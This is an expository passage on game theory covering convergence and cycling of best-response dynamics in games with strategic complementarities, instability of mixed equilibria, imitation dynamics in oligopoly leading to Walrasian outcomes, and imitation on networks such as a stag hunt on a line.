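If the firms start at (A, B) and revise at the same time, they swap places forever, as Ada and Ben did in the search game. Two firms can avoid this by taking turns, but taking turns is not enough with three firms.

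### A cycle with one firm moving at a time

Now suppose three firms form a ring. Firm 1 earns 1 if it matches firm 2, firm 2 earns 1 if it matches firm 3, and firm 3 earns 1 if it matches firm 1. A firm that doesn't match earns 0. Firm 1's gain from switching from A to B is −1 when firm 2 uses A and 1 when firm 2 uses B, and firm 3's choice doesn't affect it. The gain therefore never falls when another firm moves from A to B. The same holds for the other two firms, so this game also has increasing differences.

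The firms start at (A, B, A) and revise in the order 1, 2, 3, always choosing their best response.

| Revision | Firm revising | What it sees | New state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Firm 1 | Firm 2 uses B | (B, B, A) |
| 2 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 uses A | (B, A, A) |
| 3 | Firm 3 | Firm 1 uses B | (B, A, B) |
| 4 | Firm 1 | Firm 2 uses A | (A, A, B) |
| 5 | Firm 2 | Firm 3 uses B | (A, B, B) |
| 6 | Firm 3 | Firm 1 uses A | (A, B, A) |

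After six revisions the firms are back where they started, having visited every state except the two equilibria. No firm makes a mistake or breaks a tie. Each revision raises the reviser's payoff from 0 to 1, but the firm following the reviser no longer matches it, so that firm's payoff drops from 1 to 0.

If the firms revise in the order 3, 2, 1 instead, firm 3 stays at A because firm 1 uses A. Firm 2 then moves to A, so all three firms use A.

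### Cycles within the bounds

The cycle is an adaptive process in Milgrom and Roberts's sense, since each firm best responds to what the others are doing. Their Theorem 8 guarantees only that such a process ends up between the lowest and highest equilibria. In this game those equilibria are all-A and all-B, which are also the lowest and highest states, so the theorem doesn't rule out any state.

Tighter bounds don't prevent cycles either. *On sequences of iterations of increasing and continuous mappings on complete lattices* (Olszewski, 2021) studies two team members who each choose an effort between 0 and 1. Each member's payoff is the lower of the two efforts minus c times their own effort, with c between 0 and 1. The best response is to match the other member, so every pair of equal efforts is an equilibrium. If the members start at 0.2 and 0.7 and revise at the same time, they swap efforts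 forever. Milgrom and Roberts's bounds for this game are 0 and 1.

Olszewski obtains bounds on play that depend on the starting point. He takes the join of all states from round k on, lets k grow, and then applies best responses repeatedly to the result. If best responses are continuous, this leads to an equilibrium that bounds play from above, and the same procedure with the meet gives one that bounds it from below. For the two team members, the bounds are 0.7 and 0.2. These are the tightest bounds that equilibria can provide, but the members still swap between them.

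Play that starts at the lowest state still converges, as in the price game, because each increase can only lead to further increases, so play can't return to a state it has left. This holds whether players revise together or one at a time, and from any state in which nobody wants to move down. From the highest state, or any state in which nobody wants to move up, play falls and converges in the same way.

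A cycle therefore needs one firm that wants to move up and another that wants to move down in the same state. Each of the six states in the ring has exactly one firm of each kind. At (A, B, A), for example, firm 1 wants to move up to B and firm 2 wants to move down to A. A standard launched in a market where everyone uses the old one may fail to spread, but no adopter will later go back. Adopters can go back when both standards already have users who don't match the firms they depend on.

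### Up first, then down

Some activation orders never lead the ring to an equilibrium, but others do so quickly. In any group of n agents with two actions and monotone rules, including rules that don't come from payoffs, every state has some sequence of at most 2n single revisions that leads to an equilibrium.

1. As long as any agent at the low action wants to move up, let one such agent revise. Each revision moves one agent up and none down, so this phase ends after at most n revisions. At that point, nobody at the low action wants to move up.
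2. As long as any agent at the high action wants to move down, let one such agent revise. This phase also takes at most n revisions, and afterwards nobody at the high action wants to move down.

The second phase doesn't make anyone want to move up again. Every agent at the low action during that phase either started the phase there or moved there during it, and in both cases the agent's rule selected the low action at some earlier point in the phase. The state has only fallen since then, so a monotone rule still selects the low action. When the phase ends, nobody wants to move in either direction, so the state is a rest point.

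If agents revise at random, nobody needs to arrange the right order. Suppose each revision goes to one of the n agents, chosen uniformly at random. From any state, the next 2n draws include the required sequence with probability at least 1/n²ⁿ. The probability of missing it in every successive block of 2n draws shrinks to zero as the number of blocks grows, so the group reaches a rest point with probability 1.

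In the ring, the firms settle quickly. At every state outside equilibrium, one firm would keep its technology, one would switch and bring all three into agreement, and one would switch and continue the cycle. Each random revision therefore ends the process with probability 1/3, and the chance that the firms are still unsettled after ten revisions is about 1.7%. From (A, B, A), they end at all-A with probability 2/3 and at all-B with probability 1/3. The general bound is far weaker. For ten agents, it guarantees only that the chance of settling in each block of 20 revisions is at least 1 in 10²⁰, which is enough to prove that the group will settle but gives almost no information about when.

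The argument also works with more than two actions if each action is a single number and best responses are unique. Players who want to move up switch to their best responses first, then those who want to move down do the same. With m actions per player, each phase takes at most n(m − 1) revisions. When actions have several parts, a best response may be higher in one part and lower in another, so the revision fits neither phase.

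Kukushkin, Takahashi and Yamamori covered that case in 2005. An improvement path is a sequence of single revisions, each of which raises the reviser's payoff. They proved that in every finite game with strategic complementarities, some improvement path leads from any state to a pure equilibrium. Some steps may have to be improvements that are not best responses, but best responses are enough if every action is a single number. Not every improvement path reaches an equilibrium, since the ring also has one that never ends.

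Sakhaei, Maleki and Ramazi (2022), in *Equilibration Analysis and Control of Coordinating Decision-Making Populations*, prove convergence under random activation without ordering the actions. They call an agent coordinating if its preferred action can change only to one that somebody has newly taken up. With two actions, an agent is coordinating exactly when its rule is monotone. For any number of actions, they construct a list of agents that, activated in order, leads to a rest point from every starting state. For three agents, the list is 1, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2, 1. For ten agents, it has 295 entries, while the up-then-down procedure for two actions needs at most 20 revisions because it picks each agent based on the current state. Random activation eventually produces every finite list of agents, so here too the population converges with probability 1.

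### Thresholds and mutual influence

Most firms deal with more than one partner. Suppose a firm uses the same standard with all k of its partners and adds up its payoffs from them. The table gives its payoff from one partner, with an example value for each letter.

| | Partner uses A | Partner uses B |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm uses A** | d = 2 | c = 1 |
| **Firm uses B** | b = 0 | a = 5 |

If n of the k partners use B, the firm earns an + b(k − n) by using B and cn + d(k − n) by using A. The difference is

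(a − b − c + d)n − (d − b)k.

The factor in front of n is the amount by which the gain from B rises when a partner moves from A to B. In the example, the gain rises from −2 to 4, so the factor is 6. If the factor is positive, B is the better choice whenever the share of partners using it, n/k, is above

τ = (d − b)/(a − b − c + d).

Best response in a coordination game is therefore a threshold rule. In the example, τ is 1/3, and a firm with six partners switches to B once three of them use it. If exactly two use B, both standards earn 10 and the firm keeps its current one. Xia, McAvoy and Su (2025), in *Behavioral alignment in social networks*, derive the rule in this form and use it to study networks in which one randomly chosen individual revises at a time.

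In their networks, if one individual's payoff depends on another's choice, the reverse is also true. This mutual influence rules out cycles like the one in the ring when firms revise one at a time, in any order. We can show this by scoring each partnership a − c = 4 if both firms use B, d − b = 2 if both use A, and 0 if they don't match. When a firm with n partners at B switches from A to B, the total score changes by 4n − 2(k − n) = 6n − 2k, which equals the change in the firm's own payoff. Every revision that benefits the reviser therefore raises the total, and because there are only finitely many states, such revisions must end.

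A function of this kind, which rises whenever a reviser gains, is a potential function. The ring can't have one, because the function would have to rise six times in a row and end at its starting value. Influence in the ring runs in only one direction. If each firm instead earned 1 for every match with either of the other two, only firm 2 would want to switch at (A, B, A), and its move would end the process. However, a potential function doesn't rule out cycles when players revise at the same time. The two firms that swap standards forever influence each other, and their game has a potential function.

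Potential functions don't depend on increasing differences either. The scoring argument works for any values of a, b, c and d, including values that make players prefer to differ from their partners. Complementarity and mutual influence are therefore separate reasons for convergence. If the rules are only monotone, single revisions in random order reach a rest point, though some orders may cycle. Mutual influence of this kind guarantees that every order reaches a rest point, as long as everyone keeps getting chances to revise.

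Neither reason determines which equilibrium the group reaches. Milgrom and Roberts describe a team of managers who all want to maximise their firm's profit. Since profit is a potential function, managers who revise one at a time can't cycle. But if the game has several equilibria, they may get stuck at one where profit is below its maximum, because no manager can raise profit alone.

There can be very many equilibria. Xia and colleagues consider a chain of hubs, each with its own group of partners that deal only with that hub. Suppose there are ten hubs, each with seven partners, and τ is 1/3. An inner hub has five partners of its own and two neighbouring hubs, while a hub at either end has six of its own and one neighbour. A firm whose only partner is a hub always matches it. A hub at B therefore has at least five of its seven partners at B, which is more than a third, and a hub at A has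 at most two partners at B, which is less than a third, so no hub wants to switch, whatever the other hubs do. Since each hub can be at either A or B, these 62 firms have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equilibria, and Theorem 5 identifies only the lowest and the highest. If we remove the hubs' own partners, leaving a simple chain, the only equilibria are all-A and all-B.

In simulated networks of 30 individuals with four partners each on average, Xia and colleagues found fewer equilibria when an individual's partners were more often partners of each other. Groups also took longer to settle when the average path between two individuals was longer.

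### An order chosen after the fact

These results assume that the order of the actions is given. In *A Characterization of Strategic Complementarities*, Echenique (2001) lets the analyst choose the order and finds that every game with at least two pure equilibria has monotone best responses under some order.

To construct the order, we pick any two equilibria, place one below every other state and the other above every other state, and leave the remaining states unranked against each other. This gives a complete lattice, because any two unranked states have the low equilibrium as their meet and the high one as their join. Best responses are monotone because every ranked pair involves one of the two equilibria, and each equilibrium is a best response to itself, which keeps the low one at the bottom of the order and the high one at the top.

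So knowing that some order makes best responses monotone gives us almost no prediction in a game with several equilibria. The lowest and highest equilibria are then the lowest and highest states, and the bounds between them cover the whole game. Echenique also shows that a more careful choice of order doesn't always help. In the matching game with two firms, simultaneous best responses turn (A, B) into (B, A) and vice versa. If an order placed one of these states below the other, applying best responses to both would reverse their ranking, so no order that makes best responses monotone can rank them. Their meet and join must then be the two equilibria. Because of this swap, the equilibria are the extreme states under every suitable order, and the bounds stay wide.

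For finite games with a single equilibrium and unique best responses, a suitable order exists exactly when players who repeatedly best-respond at the same time never cycle. Such an order exists even for some zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss.

The constructed order requires the analyst to know the equilibria in advance. It also ranks states of the whole group, while a natural order ranks each player's own actions, and the up-then-down argument works only with a natural order. One of Echenique's examples shows the difference. Two firms each choose among four actions, W, X, Y and Z, and the row firm's payoff is listed first.

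| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **W** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **X** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Y** | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Z** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game has two pure equilibria, (W, W) and (Z, Z), so Echenique's construction applies. But if both firms start at X, the row firm moves to Y, the column firm follows, the row firm moves back to X, and the column firm follows again. At each of these four states only one firm can gain by moving, and only by one move, so they stay in the cycle even when activated at random. Therefore no ranking of each firm's actions from lowest to highest makes best responses monotone here, because the up-then-down argument would provide a way out. Convergence under random activation is a real prediction for games whose actions have such a ranking.

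A natural order also restricts how equilibria can respond to change. If firms are ranked by whether they have adopted the new standard, a subsidy for adopters can't reduce adoption in the lowest or the highest equilibrium. Echenique shows that an order chosen afterwards can't explain every such response. Suppose a subsidy moves the group from equilibrium e to equilibrium e′, and that in some other state x, best responses led to e′ before the subsidy and lead to e after it. For the subsidy to raise both the equilibrium and all best responses, an order would have to place e below e′ because of the move and e′ below e because of the best responses at x, which is impossible.

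Echenique compares complementarity to compactness in mathematics. Most spaces that economists work with can be made compact, but compactness is still useful when combined with what else they know about a particular space.

### Firms that randomise

Games with several pure equilibria usually have mixed ones too. Suppose both firms want a common standard, but firm 1 prefers A and firm 2 prefers B. If both use A, firm 1 earns 2 and firm 2 earns 1. If both use B, the payoffs are reversed, and if they don't match, both earn 0. In the mixed equilibrium, firm 1 chooses B with probability 1/3 and firm 2 chooses it with probability 2/3, which leaves each firm indifferent between the two standards. They match only 4/9 of the time, and each earns 2/3 on average, less than the 1 it would earn if both used the standard it likes less.

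Economists often ignore such equilibria, and Echenique and Edlin (2004) justify this in *Mixed equilibria are unstable in games of strategic complements*. Suppose each firm believes the other is slightly more likely to choose B than it is in equilibrium. Both firms then strictly prefer B and choose it. Each sees the other choose B and has no reason to lower its estimate, so both keep choosing B, however small the initial error was. Such errors are likely to arise, because in the mixed equilibrium both firms choose B in 2/9 of all rounds and will eventually see several such rounds in a row.

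Echenique and Edlin prove that this happens in every supermodular game with strictly increasing differences, at any equilibrium in which at least two players randomise. They assume that players maximise their current payoff given their beliefs, without trying to influence later play. They also assume that players who see others act at least as high as anything they had thought possible don't then expect lower actions. Best response and fictitious play satisfy this second assumption, and so does Bayesian learning if a player can rank the possible strategies of the others from low to high. The proof relies on players responding to the error by more than the error itself. If they expect slightly higher actions from others, all their best responses are at least as high as the highest action that was optimal in the mixed equilibrium.

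John Harsanyi's standard defence of mixed equilibria is that players may only appear to randomise, because each has small, hidden reasons to prefer one action. Echenique and Edlin show that these equilibria are also unstable if the hidden reasons are small enough compared with the error in beliefs. They don't show that an arbitrarily small error is enough when the size of the hidden reasons is fixed.

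By Theorem 5, mixed equilibria can't lie outside the range of the pure ones. Echenique (2000) adds in *Mixed Equilibria in Games of Strategic Complementarities* that when actions are single numbers, the game remains supermodular if players can choose lotteries over them. When actions have several parts, the lotteries don't form a lattice, and the 2026 version of the paper by Che and colleagues covers how mixed equilibria respond to changes in a parameter in that case.

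Pure equilibria can be unstable too. When a game has several, none attracts play from every starting point, because play that starts at another equilibrium stays there. *On the Existence of Stable Equilibria in Monotone Games* proves that under very general conditions at least one equilibrium is locally stable, but it also gives examples of games with strategic complementarities that have no stable equilibrium.

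An unstable mixed equilibrium can still help predict where play will go. If two firms have the payoffs in the threshold example, each chooses B with probability 1/3 in the mixed equilibrium, which equals the threshold τ. If both firms initially believe the other will choose B with probability above 1/3, both choose B and keep doing so. If both believe this probability is below 1/3, they stay with A, although each would earn 5 instead of 2 if they switched together.

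## Firms that copy the most profitable rival

In the price game, a firm that charges pᵢ against a rival's pⱼ sells 12 − 2pᵢ + pⱼ units and has no costs. Two best responders each end up charging 4. We now replace best response with imitation. After each round, both firms see both prices and both profits, and each takes the price of whichever firm earned more. If they earned the same, each keeps its own price. Occasionally a firm experiments with a random multiple of 0.05 between 0 and 6.

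Without experiments, every common price is a rest point. Experiments determine which of these rest points last.

### A price cut that costs both firms money

Suppose both firms charge 4 and earn 32, and one of them tries a price of 3.5. Its profit falls to 31.5, but the cut takes customers from its rival, whose profit falls further, to 30. The rival then copies the more profitable firm, and both end up earning 29.75. The table compares this experiment with five others.

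| Common price | Profit of each | Price tried | Experimenter's profit | Other firm's profit | Does the other firm copy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32 | 3.5 | 31.5 | 30 | Yes |
| 4 | 32 | 4.5 | 31.5 | 34 | No |
| 3.5 | 29.75 | 3 | 28.5 | 28 | Yes |
| 2 | 20 | 3 | 24 | 22 | Yes |
| 3 | 27 | 2.5 | 25 | 25.5 | No |
| 3 | 27 | 3.75 | 28.125 | 29.25 | No |

If one firm charges p′ and the other p, the first firm's profit minus the second's is

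p′(12 − 2p′ + p) − p(12 − 2p + p′) = (p′ − p)(12 − 2(p′ + p)).

The right-hand side equals 2(p − 3)² − 2(p′ − 3)², so the firm whose price is closer to 3 always earns more. If both firms charge 3, a firm that experiments with any other price earns less than its rival. This includes the best response of 3.75, which raises the experimenter's own profit but raises the rival's by more. From any other common price, an experiment that lands closer to 3 succeeds.

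The firms can therefore leave 3 only if both experiment in the same round. If each firm experiments in 1% of rounds, at least one experiments about every 50 rounds, but both do so together only about once in 10,000 rounds. As experiments become rarer, the share of time that both firms spend at 3 approaches 100%. Economists call a state stochastically stable if its share of time does not shrink to zero as experiments become rarer. We call such states long-run outcomes.

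### What the comparison leaves out

The game is still supermodular and dominance solvable, and its only equilibrium is a price of 4. Imitators settle at a price of 3 because they respond to relative payoff, a firm's own profit minus its rival's. Each firm's profit contains the product of the two prices, pᵢpⱼ. This term gives the game its increasing differences, but it is the same for both firms, so it cancels when they compare profits.

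That leaves p(12 − 2p), the profit a firm would earn if its rival charged nothing. This profit is highest at a price of 3, which the second round of eliminating dominated prices removes.

Imitation violates condition A6, which defines adaptive dynamics. After firms have played 3 for a long time, the only undominated response is 3.75, but imitators keep playing 3.

The rule isn't monotone either, because a higher price by firm 2 can lead firm 1 to choose a lower one. If firm 1 charges 4 and firm 2 charges 1.5, firm 1 earns 22 and firm 2 earns 19.5, so firm 1 keeps its price. If firm 2 charges 2.5 instead, firm 1 earns 26 and firm 2 earns 27.5, so firm 1 drops its price to 2.5.

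*The evolutionary stability of perfectly competitive behavior* (Alós-Ferrer and Ania, 2005) builds on a definition that M. E. Schaffer proposed in 1988. An action is evolutionarily stable in a finite population if, when everyone plays it, a single player who switches to another action never earns more than the rest. Such an action is a symmetric Nash equilibrium of the game in which players care about relative payoffs. It need not be an equilibrium of the original game, because a player can get ahead of the others by giving up some payoff if they lose more. Biologists call this spite, though imitators need not intend harm.

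### Quantity competition until profits vanish

Two firms choose quantities of an identical product. The price is 100 − Q, where Q is their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Each firm's best response is 45 minus half the other's output, so best responders end up producing 30 each. The price is then 40, and each firm earns 900.

Both firms sell at the same price, so as long as it is above the unit cost of 10, the firm with the larger output earns more. If one firm tries 45 while the other produces 30, the price falls to 25. The first firm's profit drops to 675 and the other's to 450, so the other firm copies the first. With both at 45, the price equals the unit cost and neither firm makes a profit.

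A firm producing q′ earns (q′ − q)(90 − q′ − q) more than a rival producing q. When q is 45, this difference equals −(q′ − 45)², so a firm that tries any other output earns less than its rival. For example, the best response to 45 is 22.5, which raises the price to 32.50 and earns the experimenting firm 506.25. The rival still producing 45 earns 1,012.50, so the experimenting firm copies it and returns to 45.

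Imitation lowers profits in both games, but far more when firms sell an identical product. Each firm's profit falls from 32 to 27 in the price game and from 900 to zero in this one.

### Vega-Redondo's theorem

Vega-Redondo (1997), in *The Evolution of Walrasian Behavior*, proved that this happens with any number of identical firms. Firms in the model choose outputs from a finite list, copy an output that earned the most in the previous round, and occasionally experiment at random. The Walrasian output, 45 in the example, is the amount that maximises a firm's profit at the market price when all firms produce it and treat that price as fixed. If demand falls strictly as the price rises, the only long-run outcome is that every firm produces the Walrasian output.

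The main step in the proof shows that firms at the Walrasian output earn more than firms at any other output, however many firms there are of each kind. At the Walrasian price, the Walrasian output is at least as profitable as any alternative. If some firms produce more, the price falls, which reduces the larger producers' revenue more. If some firms produce less, the price rises, which benefits firms at the Walrasian output more because they sell more units.

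The rest of the proof counts experiments:

1. Without experiments, the only lasting states are those in which all firms produce the same amount. From a mixed state, there is always some chance that they all copy the same output.
2. From any other common output, a single firm that tries the Walrasian output earns more than the others, who may then all copy it.
3. From the Walrasian output, a single experimenter falls behind and returns. Leaving takes at least two experiments at once.

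When experiments are rare, two simultaneous experiments are much rarer than one, so the firms spend almost all their time at the Walrasian output. Alós-Ferrer and Ania add that the expected time to reach it is inversely proportional to the probability of experimenting, whatever the number of firms.

In Vega-Redondo's model, even two firms are enough to produce the price-taking outcome, and the result depends on their being large enough to affect the price. A firm that raises its output earns more than its rivals because it lowers the price at which they sell. Economists often justify price-taking by the opposite assumption, that each firm is too small to affect the price.

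### What submodularity and supermodularity each guarantee

Two generalisations of the theorem cover aggregative games, in which a player's payoff depends only on their own action and an aggregate of everyone's actions, such as total output. An action is aggregate-taking if, when everyone plays it, it is the best choice for a player who treats the aggregate as fixed. The Walrasian output is one example.

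When firms compete on quantity, a firm gains less from producing more as total output rises. This property, called submodularity in own and total output, requires only that the price fall as output rises, whatever the costs. *Submodularity and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (Schipper, 2001) studies symmetric aggregative games with a version of this property that depends only on how payoffs rank. It proves that imitators who occasionally experiment in these games settle on the aggregate-taking action, if there is only one such action.

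Alós-Ferrer and Ania independently proved a similar result. In the submodular case, every aggregate-taking action is evolutionarily stable against any number of players who deviate to the same alternative. If the action is strictly better than every alternative at the given aggregate, it is also the only stable action and the only long-run outcome of imitation. The example with a constant unit cost doesn't meet this condition, because every output earns zero profit at a price of 10. Vega-Redondo's argument still applies, because demand is strictly decreasing.

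In the supermodular case, Alós-Ferrer and Ania prove only the converse, that every evolutionarily stable action is aggregate-taking. When a player deviates upward, the aggregate rises. In a submodular game, this makes the higher action less attractive relative to the original one, so a deviation that wouldn't raise the player's payoff at the old aggregate can't put the player ahead at the new one. In a supermodular game, the rise makes the higher action more attractive, so such a deviation may still put the player ahead.

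For example, suppose Ada and Ben each choose a search effort between 0 and 1. Each earns their own effort times the total effort, minus half the square of their own effort. If both choose 0 and take the total of 0 as fixed, any positive effort would lower their payoff, so 0 is aggregate-taking. But if Ada raises her effort to 1, the total also rises to 1, and she earns 0.5 while Ben earns 0. Ben then copies her, so 0 is not stable.

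The price game is also supermodular in a firm's own price p and the sum of both prices S, with profit p(12 − 3p + S). If both firms charge 3, S is 6, and with S fixed at 6 profit is highest at p = 3. This makes 3 aggregate-taking, which alone does not show that imitators settle there. Alós-Ferrer and Ania prove that in any symmetric game with finitely many actions, an action is the only long-run outcome of imitation if players who use it earn strictly more than players who use any alternative, however many use each. Two firms can only split one against one, so it is enough that any single deviator from 3 earns less than its rival, as we have already checked.

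In submodular aggregative games, the same check is enough with any number of players. *Fending off one Means Fending off all* (2004) proves that an action stable against one deviator is also stable against larger groups.

These results extend beyond oligopoly. Suppose two bidders compete for a prize of 100. Each wins with a probability proportional to the square root of their bid, and both pay their bids, win or lose. In the Nash equilibrium each bids 12.5 and earns 37.5 on average, while imitators bid 25 and earn 25. When people share a resource whose average return falls with use, best responders overuse it, and imitators use even more, until the average return just covers the cost.

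Imitators sometimes settle on an equilibrium. In the team-effort game, if the two members' efforts differ, the one who works less earns more, because the lower effort determines the benefit, which is the same for both. Imitators therefore end up at zero effort, the lowest equilibrium and the worst for both.

### Memory and unequal costs

In Vega-Redondo's model, firms compare only profits from the latest round, so a firm that cuts its price from 4 to 3.5 doesn't notice that it earned more before the cut. *Cournot versus Walras in Dynamic Oligopolies with Memory* (Alós-Ferrer, 2001) lets firms remember one or more earlier rounds. Firms then copy the action with the highest profit among all those they remember, still without calculating best responses.

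In the price game, one remembered round is enough to make 4 a long-run outcome again. After one firm cuts from 4 to 3.5, the highest profit either firm remembers is the 32 earned at 4, so both charge 4 in the next round. A single experiment can't move the firms away from 3 either, because a firm that tries a higher price earns less than the firm still at 3. The same holds for every common price in between, because a lower price reduces the experimenter's profit and a higher price benefits the other firm more than the experimenter. Outside this range, one experiment is enough to bring the firms to 3 or 4.

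Within the range from 3 to 4, two experiments in the same round can raise or lower the price both firms charge. If both charge 3 and both happen to try 4, each earns 32 instead of 27, and they stay at 4. If both charge 4 and one tries 3.9 while the other tries 4.1, the first earns 32.37, more than the 32 they remember earning at 4, so both move to 3.9. Every price on the list from 3 to 4 is therefore a long-run outcome.

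In Alós-Ferrer's theorem on quantity competition, all long-run outputs lie between the Nash output and the Walrasian output, and the Walrasian output is always one of them. The theorem assumes that each additional unit costs more to produce than the one before. With a constant unit cost of 10, the same calculation gives a range from 30 to 45.

Small differences in costs also undermine the prediction. *Imitation and the evolution of Walrasian behavior* (Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues, 2010) shows that with even the slightest cost difference, every state in which all firms choose the same output occurs some fraction of the time in the long run. Suppose firm 1's unit cost is 9 instead of 10 and both firms produce 45. If firm 1 tries 44, the price rises to 11, and firm 1 earns 88 while firm 2 earns 45. Firm 2 then copies the lower output, although firm 1 earned more only because of its lower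 cost. If firm 1 tries 46 instead, it earns nothing and firm 2 loses 45, so firm 2 copies that too. Still, the Walrasian output predicted behaviour well in experiments by Apesteguia and colleagues.

### Imitators among best responders

If all firms imitate, they earn less than best responders would. But in a mixed industry, imitators can earn more than best responders. Suppose one firm in the quantity example imitates and produces 45, while the other best-responds with 22.5. The imitator earns 1,012.50, so it has no reason to copy the best responder, which earns 506.25. The best responder can't improve on 22.5 as long as the imitator produces 45. The price game has a similar rest point, where an imitator charging 3 earns 29.25 and a best responder charging 3.75 earns 28.125.

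According to *Evolving Rules* (Ding, Weidenholzer and Zhang, 2025), Burkhard Schipper showed in 2009 that when a fixed group of imitators and a fixed group of best responders compete by choosing quantities, the imitators earn strictly more on average in the long run. Schipper conjectured that imitation would eventually take over if firms could occasionally switch to the rule that had performed better.

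Ding and colleagues find that this need not happen. In their model, firms can adopt only rules that are already in use, apart from rare mistakes, and they have some chance of adopting a rule with the highest average past profit. In the long run, all firms use the same rule, which can be either best response or imitation. If mistakes in choosing a rule are rarer than mistakes in choosing an output, firms produce the Nash output when they best-respond and the Walrasian output when they imitate. If both kinds of mistake are equally common, a range of other outputs can also persist among imitators.

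The example shows how best response can spread. Two imitators have produced 45 for a long time and earned nothing. One then switches to best response by mistake, produces 22.5 and earns 506.25. The remaining imitator now earns twice as much, but its average profit still includes the earlier rounds without profit, so best response has the higher average for a while and the imitator may adopt it. If it does, both firms then move to 30.

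Whether imitation takes over thus depends on which profits firms compare when they choose a rule. Imitators have the advantage when firms compare current profits, but not always when they compare long-run averages.

### How much an opponent can gain from an imitator

An opponent who knows that a firm is an imitator can predict its every move. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper (2013), in *When is tit-for-tat unbeatable?*, show that in many symmetric two-player games this knowledge barely helps the opponent get ahead. Over any number of rounds, the opponent's total lead can't exceed the largest possible payoff difference in a single round.

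In the price game, let f(p) = 12p − 2p², so that the opponent's lead in a round is f(opponent's price) − f(imitator's price). If the opponent earns more, the imitator copies the opponent's price. Otherwise, it keeps its own price, which has an f at least as high. Either way, the imitator's next f is at least as high as the opponent's current one. When we add up the leads, the opponent's f in each round but the last is therefore offset by the imitator's f in the next round, so the total lead is at most f(opponent's last price) − f(imitator's first price).

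If the imitator starts at 6, where f is 0, the opponent can gain a lead of 18 by charging 3, where f is 18. After that, the imitator also charges 3 and never falls behind again. Moving down gradually doesn't help the opponent, because charging 5, then 4, then 3 produces leads of 10, 6 and 2, which also add up to 18.

The argument applies whenever the payoff difference is the sum of one term that depends only on one player's action and another that depends only on the other's. In symmetric two-player games, this holds exactly when the game has a potential function that changes by the same amount as the payoff of whichever player changes action. Such games include all symmetric games with two actions, quantity competition with linear demand, and the search and team-effort games. In these games, the limit also protects tit-for-tat players, who always copy the opponent's last action, whether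 or not it earned more. Duersch and colleagues show that these are the only games where the limit holds for tit-for-tat.

In some other games, an opponent can exploit an imitator without limit. In rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who knows that it will copy the last winning move can beat the imitator every round. Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper prove in *Unbeatable Imitation* (2010) that, in symmetric two-player games with finitely many actions, unlimited exploitation is possible exactly when there is a set of actions in which each action earns less than some other action in the set when played against it.

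How an imitator handles ties in profit can also matter. Suppose two firms sell identical products at cost, and the one with the lower price gets all the customers. If one raises its price, both still make zero profit. An imitator that copies its rival in a tie would follow the price up, and the rival could then undercut it repeatedly as prices fall back to cost. An imitator that keeps its price in a tie avoids this.

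The limit also assumes that the game stays the same. *Once Beaten, Never Again* (Duersch, Oechssler and Schipper, 2012) mentions a study by Burkhard Hehenkamp and Oddvar Kaarbøe of a market in which conditions such as demand change quickly. In that market, a firm that adjusts its best response just as quickly can do better than an imitator if each firm's output only weakly affects the other's best choice.

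With three firms, the protection can disappear even in the quantity game. Duersch and colleagues give an example with the same price of 100 − Q and unit cost of 10, in which two firms coordinate against one imitator. In one round, the two firms each produce 22.5 and earn 1,012.50, while the imitator produces nothing. In the next round, the imitator copies them and produces 22.5, but one of the two firms now produces 68 and the other produces nothing. The price falls to 9.50, so the imitator loses 11.25, the firm producing 68 loses 34, and the idle firm has the highest profit. The imitator then copies the idle firm, and the cycle repeats. The two firms take turns making the loss of 34, and the imitator never earns a profit.

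## Networks of copiers: when they settle and when they do not

In the oligopoly examples, every firm could see every other firm's profit. In a network, agents interact only with their neighbours, and an imitator compares its own payoff only with theirs. As in the technology games, each agent uses one action with all its neighbours and adds up the payoffs. An imitator keeps its action if that action is among those that earned the most. Unless stated otherwise, agents revise their actions one at a time.

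### A stag hunt on a line

In a stag hunt, each hunter chooses between a stag, which takes two hunters to catch, and a hare, which takes one. The table gives a hunter's payoff from one neighbour.

| | Neighbour hunts stag | Neighbour hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunter hunts stag** | 8 | 0 |
| **Hunter hunts hare** | 6 | 1 |

Let stag be the higher action. The gain from hunting stag instead of hare is −1 if the neighbour hunts hare and 2 if the neighbour hunts stag, so the game has increasing differences. A best responder hunts stag when more than a third of its neighbours do.

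Four hunters stand in a line, j–i–k–l. The table shows what each earns before and after l switches from hare to stag.

| | j | i | k | l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Actions before** | Stag | Stag | Hare | Hare |
| **Payoffs before** | 8 | 8 | 7 | 1 |
| **Actions after** | Stag | Stag | Hare | Stag |
| **Payoffs after** | 8 | 8 | 12 | 0 |

Before the switch, i keeps hunting stag under either rule. A best responder earns 8 from stag and would earn only 7 from hare. An imitator sees that stag earned 8 and hare earned 7. After the switch, i's neighbours are doing the same as before, so a best responder still hunts stag. But k now earns 6 from each side, 12 in total, so an imitating i switches to hare. Adding a stag hunter has made i stop hunting stag, so imitate-the-best is not monotone in this game.

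The switch lowers i's payoff from 8 to 7 and k's from 12 to 7, so k loses the advantage that led i to copy it. Cimini notes in *Evolutionary network games* (2017) that imitators can hurt themselves in this way whenever they copy a neighbour with a higher payoff.

The effect can spread to the whole line. In the state before l's switch, k is the only imitator who wants to move. It copies i, then l copies k, and everyone hunts stag. In the state after l's switch, if i revises first, j and l then earn 0 next to hare hunters who earn 7, so both copy them and everyone hunts hare. Best responders end up hunting stag from either state.

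### Payoffs that make copying monotone

The problem arises because k, a hare hunter, earns more when a neighbour hunts stag. An agent is opponent-coordinating if, whatever action it takes, it earns at least as much when a neighbour takes the same action as when the neighbour takes a different one. In a payoff table, this means each diagonal entry must be at least as large as the other entries in its row. The stag row meets this condition (8 against 0), but the hare row does not (1 against 6). The example payoffs for choosing a technology meet it in both rows (5 against 0 and 2 against 1).

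For two actions, this condition is stronger than increasing differences. In the notation of the technology table, it requires a ≥ b and d ≥ c. Adding these inequalities gives a − b − c + d ≥ 0, which is increasing differences. The converse fails because a large positive difference in one row can outweigh a negative one in the other. In the stag hunt, the stag row contributes 8 and the hare row −5, so the sum is positive.

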